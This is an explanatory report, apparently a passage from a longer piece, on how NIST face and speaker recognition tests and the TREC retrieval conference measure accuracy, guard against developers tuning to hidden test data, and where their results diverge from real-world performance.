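Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. To compare programs fairly, NIST finds the threshold that gives each program the same chosen false match rate, then reports the program's false non-match rate at that threshold.

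Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives an example from March 2026. With its threshold set to wrongly accept one in a million pairs of different people (a false match rate, or FMR, of 0.000001), one new entry failed to match about one in 93 pairs of border photographs of the same person (a false non-match rate, or FNMR, of 0.0108), which put it in 112th place.

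Measuring such a low false match rate takes a large collection. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false match in N independent comparisons is (1 − p)^N. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/N, so a test needs at least three million comparisons without a false match to show that the rate is below one in a million. In practice it needs more, because the same photographs appear in many comparisons.

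Public tests were too small to measure very low false match rates. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of internet photographs widely used in the 2010s, has 3,000 different-person pairs in its standard test, so even a perfect result can only show that the false match rate is below about one in a thousand. Google's FaceNet reached 99.63 percent accuracy on it in 2015, which left about 22 errors in 6,000 pairs and little room to tell later systems apart. In NIST's April 2019 results, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million different-person comparisons, the best program missed 0.26 percent of same-person pairs of visa photographs, the middle-ranked one missed 3.6 percent, and some missed nearly all of them. The hidden test could still separate programs, but much of this separation was due to its size and stricter threshold, so it does not prove that developers had overfitted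 to the public photographs.

### Whether developers tuned to the hidden photographs

Nobody appears to have measured overfitting to NIST's face collections directly. As with ImageNet, a direct test would require a randomly chosen half of a collection that had gone unused for years. The available evidence comes from the collections that NIST replaced or added.

In early 2019 NIST replaced the mugshots it had used since February 2017. Error rates were substantially lower on the new set, mainly because its identity labels were more reliable. If 1 percent of the pairs labeled as the same person actually show two people, even a perfect program will appear to miss 1 percent of genuine pairs. Removing such labeling mistakes lowers every program's error rate, which can hide the increase expected if developers had overfitted to the old mugshots.

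Comparing successive entries from the same developers avoids this problem, because both entries are scored against the same labels. The tables published by Grother and colleagues include 23 developers with one entry from 2018 and another from February or March 2019, each scored on both the visa photographs and the new mugshots. NIST kept the visa photographs in use, so developers had seen scores on them before preparing their second entry, but they had not yet seen verification scores on the new mugshots. Tuning to the visa photographs should therefore produce gains there that do not carry over to the mugshots.

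Thirteen of the 23 improved on both sets, and three did worse on both. Two improved only on the mugshots, and one barely changed. The other four improved on the visa photographs but not on the mugshots:

| Developer | Visa FNMR, earlier → later entry | New mugshot FNMR | "Wild" FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemalto Cogent | 0.44% → 0.32% | 0.95% → 0.98% | 3.93% → 2.57% |
| Idemia | 0.82% → 0.65% | 1.88% → 1.99% | 3.17% → 1.61% |
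| Incode | 0.96% → 0.54% | 4.36% → 4.48% | 3.40% → 2.04% |
| Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology | 0.39% → 0.28% | 1.09% → 1.52% | 3.83% → 3.73% |

(The false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for visa photographs, 1 in 100,000 for mugshots and 1 in 200 for wild photographs.)

The first three developers did only slightly worse on the mugshots and improved considerably on the wild photographs, so their progress was not confined to the visa set. The Shenzhen entry best fits the pattern of tuning, because its error rate fell on the visa photographs while rising by more than a third on the mugshots. But the visa gain was only about 11 pairs in 10,000, and chance may explain part of it.

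Across the industry, the difference was small. Rank One compared 23 vendors' entries and found that the median vendor had cut its error rate by about 17 percent on visa photographs and 10 percent on mugshots. Either tuning or differences between the two sets of photographs could explain this gap. The new mugshots span 17 years, so programs have to recognize people who have aged, and an improvement on recent portraits may not help with that. The mugshots also weren't completely new to every developer, because NIST had already used the collection they came from in its separate test of searching large databases.

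Rankings changed more than typical error rates did. Of the ten best entries on the visa photographs at the strictest threshold, only three were also among the ten best on the mugshots. All ten still ranked in the top 41 of more than 100, so no leader on the old set did very badly on the new one. Some reordering would occur even without any tuning, because the visa photographs show people from more than 100 countries, including children, while the mugshots show adults in the United States.

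By September 2019, NIST had added a visa-border set, which included photographs from border crossings, to its verification test. Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results* reported that the Chinese company Yitu led all three rankings based on the older visa photographs, while VisionLabs led on the replacement mugshots and the visa-border photographs. These results are consistent with Yitu having benefited from long experience with the visa set, but they are weak evidence because Yitu had also placed fourth on the replacement mugshots in April, before any verification scores on them were available.

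NIST added border photographs to its search test in December 2020. In the visa-border set, programs compare a photograph from an airport immigration lane with a database of formal portraits, while the visa-kiosk set uses photographs from automated kiosks (NIST, 2021). The kiosk photographs are a useful check on tuning because they differ so much from portraits.

At least one newcomer has done well without years of feedback, which suggests that such feedback does not give developers a large advantage. An algorithm that the Kazakh startup QazSmartVision.AI submitted in January 2024 had the best result on border-kiosk photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories*. Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing* reported that by October the company led four categories,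 including mugshots. Most developers have also had few chances to tune their algorithms to the test. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* counted 814 verification algorithms from 296 developers between 2017 and 2022, an average of fewer than three each.

These results make a large industry-wide distortion unlikely. They don't rule out modest tuning by companies that enter often, which could affect the top rankings. On the visa photographs in April 2019, fourth and sixth place were only 0.07 percentage points apart.

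### What secrecy leaves open

Developers can keep receiving scores on the same hidden collection for years. In Identity Week's *ROC achieves #1 global identification accuracy in NIST FRIF fingerprint evaluation*, a press release, Rank One (now ROC) said that its competitors in NIST's fingerprint test had been entering against the same datasets "for over a decade". It also said that its own second entry was the best in substantial parts of the test, which suggests that the competitors' long exposure had not given them a decisive lead. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that NIST had closed its face recognition tests until September 2025 to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets. Replacing a collection removes the benefit of past tuning, but new results can't be compared with older ones unless NIST reruns old software on the new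 photographs.

The four-month rule applies to each participant, so several organizations with ties to one developer, such as a parent company and its subsidiary, could together enter more often and share what they learned. Each could pass the identity checks with a genuine website and company email address, and neither the FAQs nor the participation agreement sets a joint limit for them. A newcomer's success is also weaker evidence against tuning if an experienced developer supplied the technology.

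NIST does not require entries to be products on sale. NIST (2020) describes the entries in its search test as prototypes from the laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. A company can submit a version it never sells, or sell a faster, less accurate one. Rank One publishes which product version matches each of its entries, but NIST's agreement does not require other companies to do so. A buyer who relies on a published score has to ask whether the product contains the algorithm that NIST tested.

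NIST has acknowledged that internet images are not truly sequestered. This mainly affects its "wild" photographs, which resemble photojournalism. Rank One said the wild set once consisted of celebrity pictures from a US intelligence research program called Janus, and complained that it did not know whether NIST still used public images. An algorithm trained on the same pictures, or on many others of the same celebrities, would have an unfair advantage.

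The median vendor cut its errors on the wild photographs by 38 percent between the two reports, compared with 10 percent on the mugshots. Training on larger collections of internet photographs could improve real ability with unposed faces, but it could also expose a program to the test images or the people in them, and the results cannot rule out such exposure. NIST's September 2019 search report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, still included wild images, but the February 2020 edition listed only mugshots, profile views and webcam photographs.

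*Face Recognition*, a set of slides from a June 2026 talk (Grother, 2026), shows that two leading algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Algorithms have clearly improved, but a similar doubt applies to this demonstration because pictures of Lennon are everywhere online and the newer algorithms may have trained on them. Sequestered police and visa photographs give better evidence. The slides describe "broad durable gains" and plot falling error rates for Rank One's entries from 2017 to 2026.

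### From good photographs to live cameras

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), three researchers at the University of Oxford, argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Tech Policy Press) that NIST's results give a misleading picture of how face recognition performs in public places. They say the test photographs are too clear, the databases too small and the people too unrepresentative. They contrast reported accuracy of up to 99.95 percent with live trials by London's Metropolitan Police, in which an independent review could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

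The two figures measure different things, and both can be accurate. A system with an excellent test result can still produce mostly false alerts. If 10,000 people walk past a camera and the software compares each of them with a watchlist of 2,000 people, it makes 20 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, and assuming the comparisons are independent, it produces about 20 false alerts. If ten people on the list walk past and the software recognizes nine of them, only nine of about 29 alerts are correct.

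In practice the error rates themselves also rise. According to Grother's slides, face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a set of conditions on lighting, sharpness, resolution and angle. Turning the head sideways makes both missed matches and false matches more common. Very small, low-resolution images can also produce high similarity scores for different people. A poor picture can therefore lead to a false match instead of no result, which matters most to someone the police stop because of that match.

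False match rates also depend on who is photographed. Grother reports that one algorithm, tested on men aged 20 to 35 at a single fixed threshold, falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs in an eastern European example and one in 1,550 in a West African one. An operator who chose the threshold from an overall average would get far more false matches in some populations than expected.

Canmetin and colleagues' objection to database size is sound. NIST's search test is large, with up to 12 million people, but some services search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. At a fixed threshold, a larger database creates more chances for a false match. When NIST simulated airport boarding, error rates in searches among 42,000 passengers were often three times those among 420, though sometimes still below 1 percent.

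Vendors have made related complaints. Oosto, which sells video surveillance software, argued that even NIST's wild photographs are relatively clear, well lit and taken at face level, and that the test does not measure whether a system can pick a person out of a crowd. FaceTec objected that a test limited to flat images cannot assess its three-dimensional method or Apple's Face ID. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* reported both arguments. The companies have a commercial interest in explaining why a leading test does not suit their products, but NIST's documents support the main facts. The 2006 test included three-dimensional scans, but NIST wrote in its 2019 FAQs that it did not expect to test such images.

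NIST has answered mostly by stating what its results cover. One of its reports on face search excludes recognition in video, the accuracy of human examiners, and live systems that involve human operators, such as border gates. NIST's boarding study lists failures that a comparison of stored photographs cannot reveal, including mistakes in building the database and bad pictures at the gate. Grother's slides state that the tests are neither a certification nor a procurement decision. NIST has also widened its coverage. Webcam images now make up 14 percent of one dataset, according to Canmetin and colleagues, and the Face in Video Evaluation tests recognition in video, which the face search report excluded.

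Field tests can measure the rest of the system. At technology rallies organized by the US Department of Homeland Security, volunteers walk past commercial cameras, and recognition software tries to identify them from the pictures. The department reported that in its 2020 rally the median combination of camera and software identified about 93 percent of people without masks, and the best identified nearly all of them. With masks, the figures were about 77 and 96 percent. The gap between the median and the best suggests that good results are possible outside NIST's laboratory, but that buyers cannot assume they will get them. These figures cannot show whether a vendor overfitted to NIST's photographs, because the rally changed the cameras, people and conditions all at once. The department also published results under aliases, which makes it hard to compare a company's performance in the two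 tests.

The gap between test results and performance in use therefore depends mostly on what NIST measures. Software could still fail on a dark street even if its developer knew nothing about the hidden photographs and did not try to tune to them.

### Why Amazon stayed out

Amazon did not enter its face recognition service, Rekognition, in NIST's test, saying that it ran in Amazon's cloud and could not be handed over. Customers send images to Amazon's computers and receive results, so they never hold the software. NIST's procedure requires compiled libraries that run on NIST's machines without a network connection.

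Amazon's explanation is only partly convincing. NIST accepts prototypes, so Amazon could have extracted the part that compares faces and submitted that. Microsoft, which also sold face recognition through its cloud, entered algorithms in NIST's search test in 2018. But a separate component might not behave like the full service, which can combine several models and change without customers noticing. Even if the component had scored well, buyers would not have known whether the service performed as well, a problem they already have with prototypes.

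NIST could have tested the actual service by querying it remotely, but many of the photographs are police and visa records that it could not simply send to a company. Withholding only the answers, as NIST does in its speaker recognition tests, would also have meant sending companies the photographs.

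## Speaker recognition tests with withheld answers

When NIST evaluates speaker recognition, the automatic identification of people by their voices, it sends participants the test recordings and withholds only the answers. It therefore cannot control what happens to the recordings.

NIST's speaker recognition evaluations began in 1996 with ten systems and 4,000 comparisons, according to *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024). NIST has since held about 20 evaluations, and recent ones have typically involved hundreds of systems and millions of comparisons. On its *Speaker Recognition* web page, NIST says the series aims to advance the technology and find the most promising methods. NIST does not intend the results as a guide for buyers. On one results page, it says that it scored only the systems' outputs and did not evaluate the systems themselves.

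### One trial and its score

In each *trial*, the system receives a sample of a known person's voice and a test recording, and judges whether that person is speaking in the recording. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes an audio test that combined 182 speakers and 17,037 test recordings into about six million trials. The correct answer was "same speaker" in only 132,038 of them.

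The system does not answer yes or no. It returns a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln( P(recording | the known person is speaking) / P(recording | someone else is speaking) ).

A value of 0 means that the recording is equally probable whether the known person or someone else is speaking. A value of 4.6 means that it is about 99 times as probable if the known person is speaking.

The plan for the 2024 evaluation, published by NIST (2024), turns these values into a cost:

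C(θ) = P_miss(θ) + β · P_fa(θ), where β = (C_fa / C_miss) · (1 − P_target) / P_target.

At the threshold θ, P_miss is the false non-match rate and P_fa the false match rate, as in the face recognition tests. C_miss and C_fa are the costs of these two errors, and NIST sets both to 1. P_target is the assumed probability that the known person is speaking. If it is 0.01, then β is 99, so wrongly accepting 1 percent of strangers adds about as much to the total cost as missing every same-speaker trial. A system that misses 20 percent of same-speaker trials and accepts 0.1 percent of the others has a cost of 0.2 + 99 × 0.001, or about 0.3. A system with a cost above 1 is worse than rejecting every trial, which has a cost of exactly 1.

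NIST fixes the threshold in advance at ln β. With odds of 99 to 1 against a match, a system should accept only if the evidence favors a match by more than 99 to 1, which means a log-likelihood ratio above 4.6. NIST repeats the calculation with P_target at 0.005, which raises the threshold to 5.3, and averages the two detection costs.

The values therefore have to match what they are defined to represent, a property called *calibration*. If a developer added 3 to every value, the system would rank the trials just as well as before but would accept far too many of them. To separate ranking ability from calibration, NIST also calculates a *minimum cost* using the threshold that would have worked best in hindsight. The difference between this and the actual cost is due to poor calibration. Calibration errors don't affect a face recognition program's rank, because NIST finds the threshold for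 each of those programs itself.

Calibration errors can greatly raise a system's actual cost. On NIST's leaderboard for a 2020 contest, a team called LEAP had the 20th-lowest minimum cost of 33 teams, at 0.207. Its actual cost was 0.934, which put it in 27th place and meant its system was barely more useful than rejecting everyone.

### Which rules NIST can enforce

Participants in the 2024 evaluation had the recordings for at least a month. The rules forbade them to listen to the recordings, watch the videos or transcribe the speech by hand. NIST cannot check whether they complied, because it cannot tell from a list of numbers whether a person helped to produce it.

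The size of the test offers only limited protection. The 17,037 recordings in the 2021 test each contained 10 to 60 seconds of speech, or roughly 166 hours in all, so four people could have listened to everything in about a week. Matching the voices of 182 strangers, many of them speaking Cantonese or Mandarin, would have been much harder, but a cheating team could listen only to the recordings for which its system gave no clear result.

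Participants also had to judge each trial without using the other test recordings. Suppose a ten-second recording resembles the known speaker only weakly, but closely resembles a longer test recording that is a clear match. A system that compared the two could correctly accept the short one. A user who has only the short recording couldn't make that comparison, so the test would overstate how well the system works for that user. NIST also has to trust participants to follow this rule, because it doesn't have their systems and so can't run them on a few trials in isolation to see whether the values match those submitted.

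The limits on training data are slightly easier to police. In the required "fixed" condition, teams could train the speech parts of their systems only on collections NIST had chosen, and could not use speech models trained on other data. In the optional "open" condition, they could use anything they described. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, reports that the main audio system from Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory had an actual cost of 0.574 in the fixed condition and 0.366 in the open one. The temptation to cheat is considerable, because a team that secretly used the additional data in the fixed condition could have gained a similar advantage.

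NIST's main safeguard here is the system description, in which each team must list its system's components, training data, results on practice data, and time and memory requirements. NIST releases a team's results only after receiving the description and confirming that it follows the guidelines. A team can lie in the description, but other researchers may then fail to reproduce the result.

Each team must also send someone to a workshop to explain its system. The agenda for the December 2024 workshop set aside time for talks by individual teams and a long discussion on each of the two days (NIST, 2024). NIST can easily see who attends, and it can check that a team has answered every trial and submitted no more than three systems for each track and training condition, with one submission per system. Each team names one of these as its primary system, so it has little chance to benefit from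 a lucky entry.

Participants who break the rules are excluded from future evaluations until they commit to following them. That is mild compared with NIST's face recognition program, which deletes all of an offender's results. But participants have less to gain from cheating here, because NIST forbids them to advertise their rank or claim to have won. NIST's summary charts leave out the teams' names, and a team may identify only itself. The disadvantage of this anonymity is that a company can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one.

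### Progress and test sets in telephone speech

In 2019 and 2020, NIST added contests that worked like Kaggle's. Teams could enter repeatedly, and NIST scored each entry on two sets of trials without revealing which trials belonged to which set. For the 2019 contest, NIST assigned 30 percent of the speakers to a *progress set*, whose scores appeared on the leaderboard, and the other 70 percent to a *test set*, which determined the final results (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020, *The 2019 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation CTS Challenge*). The contest drew 1,347 entries from 51 teams.

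The final test is stricter when it uses different speakers from the progress set, not just different trials. In an earlier NIST contest, the same speakers appeared in both sets, according to a conference talk transcribed by SuperLectures. A team that had adapted its system to particular voices in the progress set would have kept some of the benefit in the final test.

The second contest began in August 2020 and allowed three entries a day. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that 33 teams had made more than 4,400 entries by December 2021, or about 133 each. Participants could in principle have used the majority-vote attack known from machine learning contests, but the progress set had about 417,000 trials, so 133 random entries would have raised a guesser's accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

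Ordinary tuning was more likely, and I4U, a collaboration of research groups that came second, described it openly in *I4U System Description for NIST SRE'20 CTS Challenge* (Lee, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2022). One member, THUEE, which also competed on its own and came first, had used leaderboard results to choose the data for adapting its system. I4U also subtracted 2 from all the values it submitted, which made its entry look slightly worse. The leaderboard replaced a team's entry only when a new one had a lower actual cost, so this left room to replace the entry later with a system that separated speakers better.

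If such tuning had caused much overfitting, I4U should have done worse on the test set than on the progress set. The sets might also differ in difficulty, so a system that nobody tuned to the leaderboard is a useful comparison. *NIST SRE CTS Superset* (2021) gives results for NIST's baseline system with two methods of comparing voices, cosine and PLDA. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where a system's false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

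| System | Equal error rate, progress → test | Minimum cost, progress → test | Actual cost, progress → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I4U | 2.53% → 2.91% | 0.077 → 0.066 | 0.094 → 0.070 |
| NIST baseline, cosine | 4.37% → 4.74% | 0.190 → 0.206 | not calibrated |
| NIST baseline, PLDA | 4.62% → 4.67% | 0.221 → 0.224 | not calibrated |

I4U's costs were lower on the test set than on the progress set, although the baseline did slightly worse on the test set. Overfitting to the leaderboard, which ranked teams by cost, would have had the opposite effect. The minimum cost is the safer comparison because I4U's subtraction affected the actual cost. I4U's equal error rate rose by 15 percent, more than the baseline's, so I4U may have overfit somewhat at thresholds other than the one that determined the ranking. With only 130 speakers in the progress set, chance could also explain part of these differences.

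The same pattern held for most teams. Sadjadi and colleagues found slightly better results on the test set overall and suggested that it was easier because it included ten languages with fewer than ten speakers each. Every trial compared recordings in the same language, so with fewer speakers there were fewer people a system could mistake for one another. The baseline's results do not support this explanation, since they were no better on the test set.

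NIST also published the test leaderboard and updated it periodically, which weakens the comparison. Teams could have learned from both sets, and this would have reduced the difference between them.

I4U's results worsened much more between its own practice data and NIST's hidden data. Its actual cost was 0.043 on a practice set the group had assembled from the 2016 and 2018 evaluations, compared with 0.094 on the progress set and 0.070 on the test set. The increase probably came partly from tuning to the practice set and partly from new languages and recording conditions. NIST had made those languages and conditions harder to prepare for by not revealing until December 2021 which collections the recordings came from.

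### New languages and the 2024 evaluation

The 2016 evaluation was the first to take all its practice and test recordings from a collection made outside North America. In *The 2016 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Sadjadi, Kheyrkhah and colleagues report that results seemed much worse than in 2010 and 2012, probably because the languages and telephone networks had changed, though they caution that the tests are hard to compare. The leading teams still calibrated their systems well. NIST had given them labeled calls from 20 speakers of Cebuano and Mandarin, and more than 2,200 unlabeled calls in the two test languages, Tagalog and Cantonese. Teams had to use this material well to get the best results.

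In 2024, a leading team's experience showed how easily calibration can fail. That year's recordings came from TELVID, a new collection of telephone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Some trials compared a telephone call with a video's audio, or speech in two different languages. The voice samples contained about 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech, while the test recordings could be as short as five seconds, and some had several speakers. There was an audio track, a visual track for recognizing faces in videos, and an audio-visual track that combined the two.

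For practice, teams received labeled recordings of only 20 people from the new collection. The Johns Hopkins and MIT team adapted its systems to these 20 voices and, in one version, also used them for calibration. The adapted systems separated these voices unusually well, and the calibration was correct only if they separated unfamiliar voices just as clearly. With this calibration, the team's best single system had an actual cost of 1.04 on the evaluation data, worse than rejecting every trial. Its minimum cost was 0.379, so it could still tell speakers apart.

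In another version, Villalba and colleagues adapted the system to ten of the speakers and tested it on the other ten, then did the reverse, and calibrated on the combined results. This gave an actual cost of 0.395. Before the deadline they did not know which calibration to trust, so they submitted a mixture, which gave 0.457. They could identify the best choice only after the evaluation.

Even with this kind of cross-checking, the practice results were too optimistic. The actual cost of the team's main open system rose from 0.252 on the practice speakers to 0.366 in the evaluation, and that of its fixed system rose from 0.490 to 0.574. Poor calibration accounts for about 40 percent of the open system's increase, and the rest comes from a rise in its minimum cost, from 0.249 to 0.318. The equal error rate fell from 4.40 to 3.60 percent, however, so the evaluation was not harder in every respect.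 The practice results also led the team to choose a weaker single model for the fixed condition. That model had a cost of 0.709 in the evaluation, against 0.613 for a similar model that had done slightly worse in practice.

A difference in recording type mattered more than a difference in language. After the team corrected the calibration, its main open system had a detection cost of 0.269 when both recordings in a trial came from the same type of source, and 0.393 when one was a telephone call and the other a video. The cost was 0.311 for trials in the same language and 0.350 for trials in different languages.

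*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, by Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), reports that 11 teams from 26 organizations took part in 2024. There were 15 teams from 23 organizations in 2021 and 43 teams in 2016. Since 2019, teams have had to qualify for the main evaluation. In 2024, at least one member of each team had to have taken part successfully before or submitted a "reasonable" entry to the telephone contest. The word "reasonable" excludes teams that submit random numbers just to qualify. Three of the 33 teams on the 2020 leaderboard had equal error rates of about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

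Greenberg and colleagues found that combining sound and pictures gave much better results than either alone. The Johns Hopkins and MIT team's open systems had detection costs of 0.366 for audio and 0.087 for audio-visual recognition, and its face recognition system had a detection cost of 0.169, although the tracks used different trials. Unrestricted training data also helped considerably. The length of the voice samples mattered less than the organizers had expected, and some systems did better with three ten-second samples than with three 60-second samples.

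Single models were competitive with combinations of several models. The Johns Hopkins and MIT team still reduced its detection cost by 20 percent in the open condition by combining models. That gain shrank to 16 percent after it corrected the calibration of the individual models, because combining them had partly compensated for the poor calibration.

### How old tests become training data

After an evaluation, the recordings and answers eventually become public through the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects speech and text for research. The consortium released the test set and answers from the 2019 telephone contest as *2019 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Test Set* (2023). *2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Development and Test Set* (2025) came out four years after the 2021 evaluation. Some sets take much longer, and the answers and more than 10,000 hours of recordings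 from 2012 did not come out until July 2026, as *2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Test Set* (2026).

Participants often get the material before its general release. NIST put the 2016 and 2021 test sets on the list of permitted training data for the 2024 evaluation, more than a year before the 2021 set became generally available. The list also included the CTS Superset, a collection of over 600,000 telephone recordings from 6,867 speakers that NIST had compiled in 2021 from evaluations held between 1996 and 2012.

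Publishing an old test lets researchers reproduce results, look for wrong labels and train better systems. It also contaminates that test, so each new evaluation needs recordings that participants don't already have. For the 2021 and 2024 collections, the consortium recruited speakers to call friends and relatives, film themselves and supply photographs of their faces.

NIST can reuse a collection of recordings in later tests if it holds parts of it back from earlier ones. For the 2020 contest, it took telephone calls from two older collections and used only the side of each conversation that earlier tests had left out. Participants had not heard these voices, but they already had recordings of other people from the same collections, which may have helped them prepare. That is probably why NIST kept the sources secret.

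The unused sides had no reliable speaker labels. For one collection, NIST started by assuming that each telephone number belonged to one person. It then used a speaker recognition system and extensive listening to find numbers that several people had shared and people who had used several numbers. Using a recognition system to correct the labels could make the test too easy for similar systems. If the system wrongly matched two similar voices and the listeners did not notice, the answer key would contain the error, and a similar system that made the same error would be scored as correct.

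Replacing the test data often also makes progress hard to measure. In face recognition, NIST can rerun old software on new photographs, but it has never received the speaker recognition systems, so it would have to ask the teams to keep them working and run them again.

### The sequestered pilot of 2024

In February 2024, NIST announced a speaker recognition test that would work more like its face recognition program. Renewed interest within the US government prompted the plan, according to NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024). The first round was to be a pilot for invited participants. Later rounds would be open to others and run every year or continuously, with recordings new to participants.

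Developers would submit their systems as containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, including the trained model in this case. NIST would run the containers on an air-gapped computer, one with no connection to outside networks. Participants would not get access to the test recordings during or after the evaluation. As in the face recognition tests, NIST and the developers would first compare results on a validation set.

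This design would replace two of the honor rules with physical control. Participants could not listen to the test recordings because they would never receive them. NIST would also control how each system started, which voice samples and trials it received, and what happened to its output, so it could present one trial at a time and restart the system between trials to prevent anything from carrying over from earlier recordings. NIST would still have to trust participants to follow the limits on training data, because a finished model does not come with a reliable record of the data used to train it.

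NIST could reuse the recordings for several rounds, but researchers would lose the new training data that each evaluation has supplied. NIST would also have to provide the computing power that participants now supply.

NIST appears to have published no results from the pilot and no list of participants. In June 2026, the web page still showed the pilot's status as of February 2024. It had a request for comments on a draft plan by the end of that month, but the plan and the instructions for validation and encryption were marked "TBD". A call for papers from Odyssey 2026 (2026), a speaker recognition workshop, described the ordinary 2024 evaluation as the most recent one and announced a panel on future plans, but did not mention the pilot.

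NIST may not have abandoned the idea. Its main web page on speaker recognition, last updated in April 2025, still said that the next evaluation would take place in fall 2023, so an outdated page is weak evidence that a plan was dropped. NIST may also have run the pilot for government users and kept the results private.

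## Text retrieval tests with new questions every year

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has sponsored every year since 1991, tests how well systems find documents that answer a request. Each round uses new questions, and people work out the answers only after all the results are in, so NIST has no answers to hide while participants are working. NIST then publishes the answers, and researchers reuse them for years under much weaker safeguards.

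### One round of TREC

TREC consists of tracks, each devoted to one kind of search. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes the standard procedure. All participants receive the same collection of documents and the same new *topics*, which are written descriptions of what a searcher wants to know. Each team runs its own system and sends back a *run*, a ranked list of documents for every topic. NIST merges the top documents from all the runs into a *pool* without duplicates. The person who invented the topic reads the documents in the pool and decides which are relevant. NIST uses these decisions as the answer key to score the runs.

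NIST pools documents because there are too many for people to judge them all. The 2020 Deep Learning track, which studied search with large amounts of training data, used 3.2 million web pages. Judging every page for the 45 queries that NIST scored in the document task would have taken about 145 million decisions. NIST made 9,098, or about 200 per query. Soboroff writes that even with pooling, a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks.

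The assessors in that track graded each page from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The main measure rewards a system for putting the best pages first:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the grade of the page in position i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible list gives a normalized score, NDCG, between 0 and 1. If a system's first three pages have grades of 3, 0 and 2, its DCG is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. If no other page is relevant, the best order would be 3, 2, 0, with a DCG of 4.26, so the system's NDCG is 0.94. The track counted the first ten results.

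### Documents that nobody judged

Suppose systems A and B take part in a round and each returns three documents. NIST pools these into a set of five different documents, and the assessor finds D1, D2 and D4 relevant. A year later, someone tests a new system, C, with the same judgments. C returns D1 and two other relevant documents, D6 and D7, that neither A nor B returned.

| System | Documents returned | Judged relevant | Measured precision | True precision |
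|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D1, D2, D3 | D1, D2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | D2, D4, D5 | D2, D4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C (later) | D1, D6, D7 | D1 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. TREC's scoring treats unjudged documents as not relevant, so C gets the lowest score even though it is the best system. The more a new method differs from those in the original round, the more this rule can lower its score.

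Researchers estimate this penalty with a *leave-out-uniques* test. They delete the relevant documents that only one team found, as if that team had not taken part, and score its runs again. In the example, deleting D4 would lower B's precision from 2/3 to 1/3. In a good collection, scores and rankings barely change, because several teams have usually found each relevant document. In TREC-8, the 1999 round, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document in the pool, compared with three for each irrelevant one, according to Soboroff.

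### Why the answers cannot leak

When a test uses new questions, there is no answer key to leak while teams prepare their runs. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2020 Deep Learning Track*, call this kind of test the gold standard for avoiding overfitting. Their track drew 123 runs from 25 groups. All the groups received 200 queries, and NIST chose which to judge only after the runs had arrived, so participants could not know which queries would count.

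The common deadline also rules out adaptive submission, because teams normally submit about three runs each before anyone has seen a result.

Participants have the queries and documents, so a person could search by hand for good answers. TREC tracks often accept such manual runs openly, and the runs improve the pool because people find documents that programs miss. Hiding that a run was manual would be gaming, but the team would be relying on its own judgment of relevance, which may differ from the assessor's.

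Participants can also practice on questions similar to the new ones. In 2020 the best run using a pretrained language model beat the best traditional run by 42 percent on short passages and by 23 percent on full documents. Craswell and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the larger gap on passages. A short passage is less likely to contain the words of the query, which hurts traditional methods more, and a public leaderboard had already let teams practice on passages.

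### A decade of improvements that did not add up

After a round, the documents, topics and judgments form a *test collection* that anyone can use to score a new system without hiring assessors. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues at the University of Melbourne gathered a decade of scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC collections. Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, often with statistical significance, but the researchers found little evidence that standard document search had improved.

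*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, covers 108 papers published between 1998 and 2008. On the standard search collections, only three papers reported a higher score than the best automatic run in the original TREC round, even though the later researchers could consult answers that the original teams did not have.

The main reason was weak baselines. Armstrong and colleagues found that baselines often scored below the median system from the original round. If that median was 0.20, for example, a researcher could improve a method from 0.15 to 0.18 and report a gain of 20 percent, and the next paper could start from 0.15 again. The 108 papers also used 83 different test collections, many of them subsets or combinations of the same 11, which made results hard to compare and let researchers choose a favorable collection.

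Overfitting to the collections should have raised scores, so the flat trend suggests that overfitting was not the main problem. The published gains look more like gaming, though not necessarily deliberate, because researchers chose comparisons that made their methods look good. Unjudged documents may have hidden some real progress, but they do not explain the weak baselines. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, had the same disadvantage on the 1998 collection, yet it outscored all but four of the results published on that collection after its release. Scores kept rising on a web search task from 2003, so a reused collection can still show improvement.

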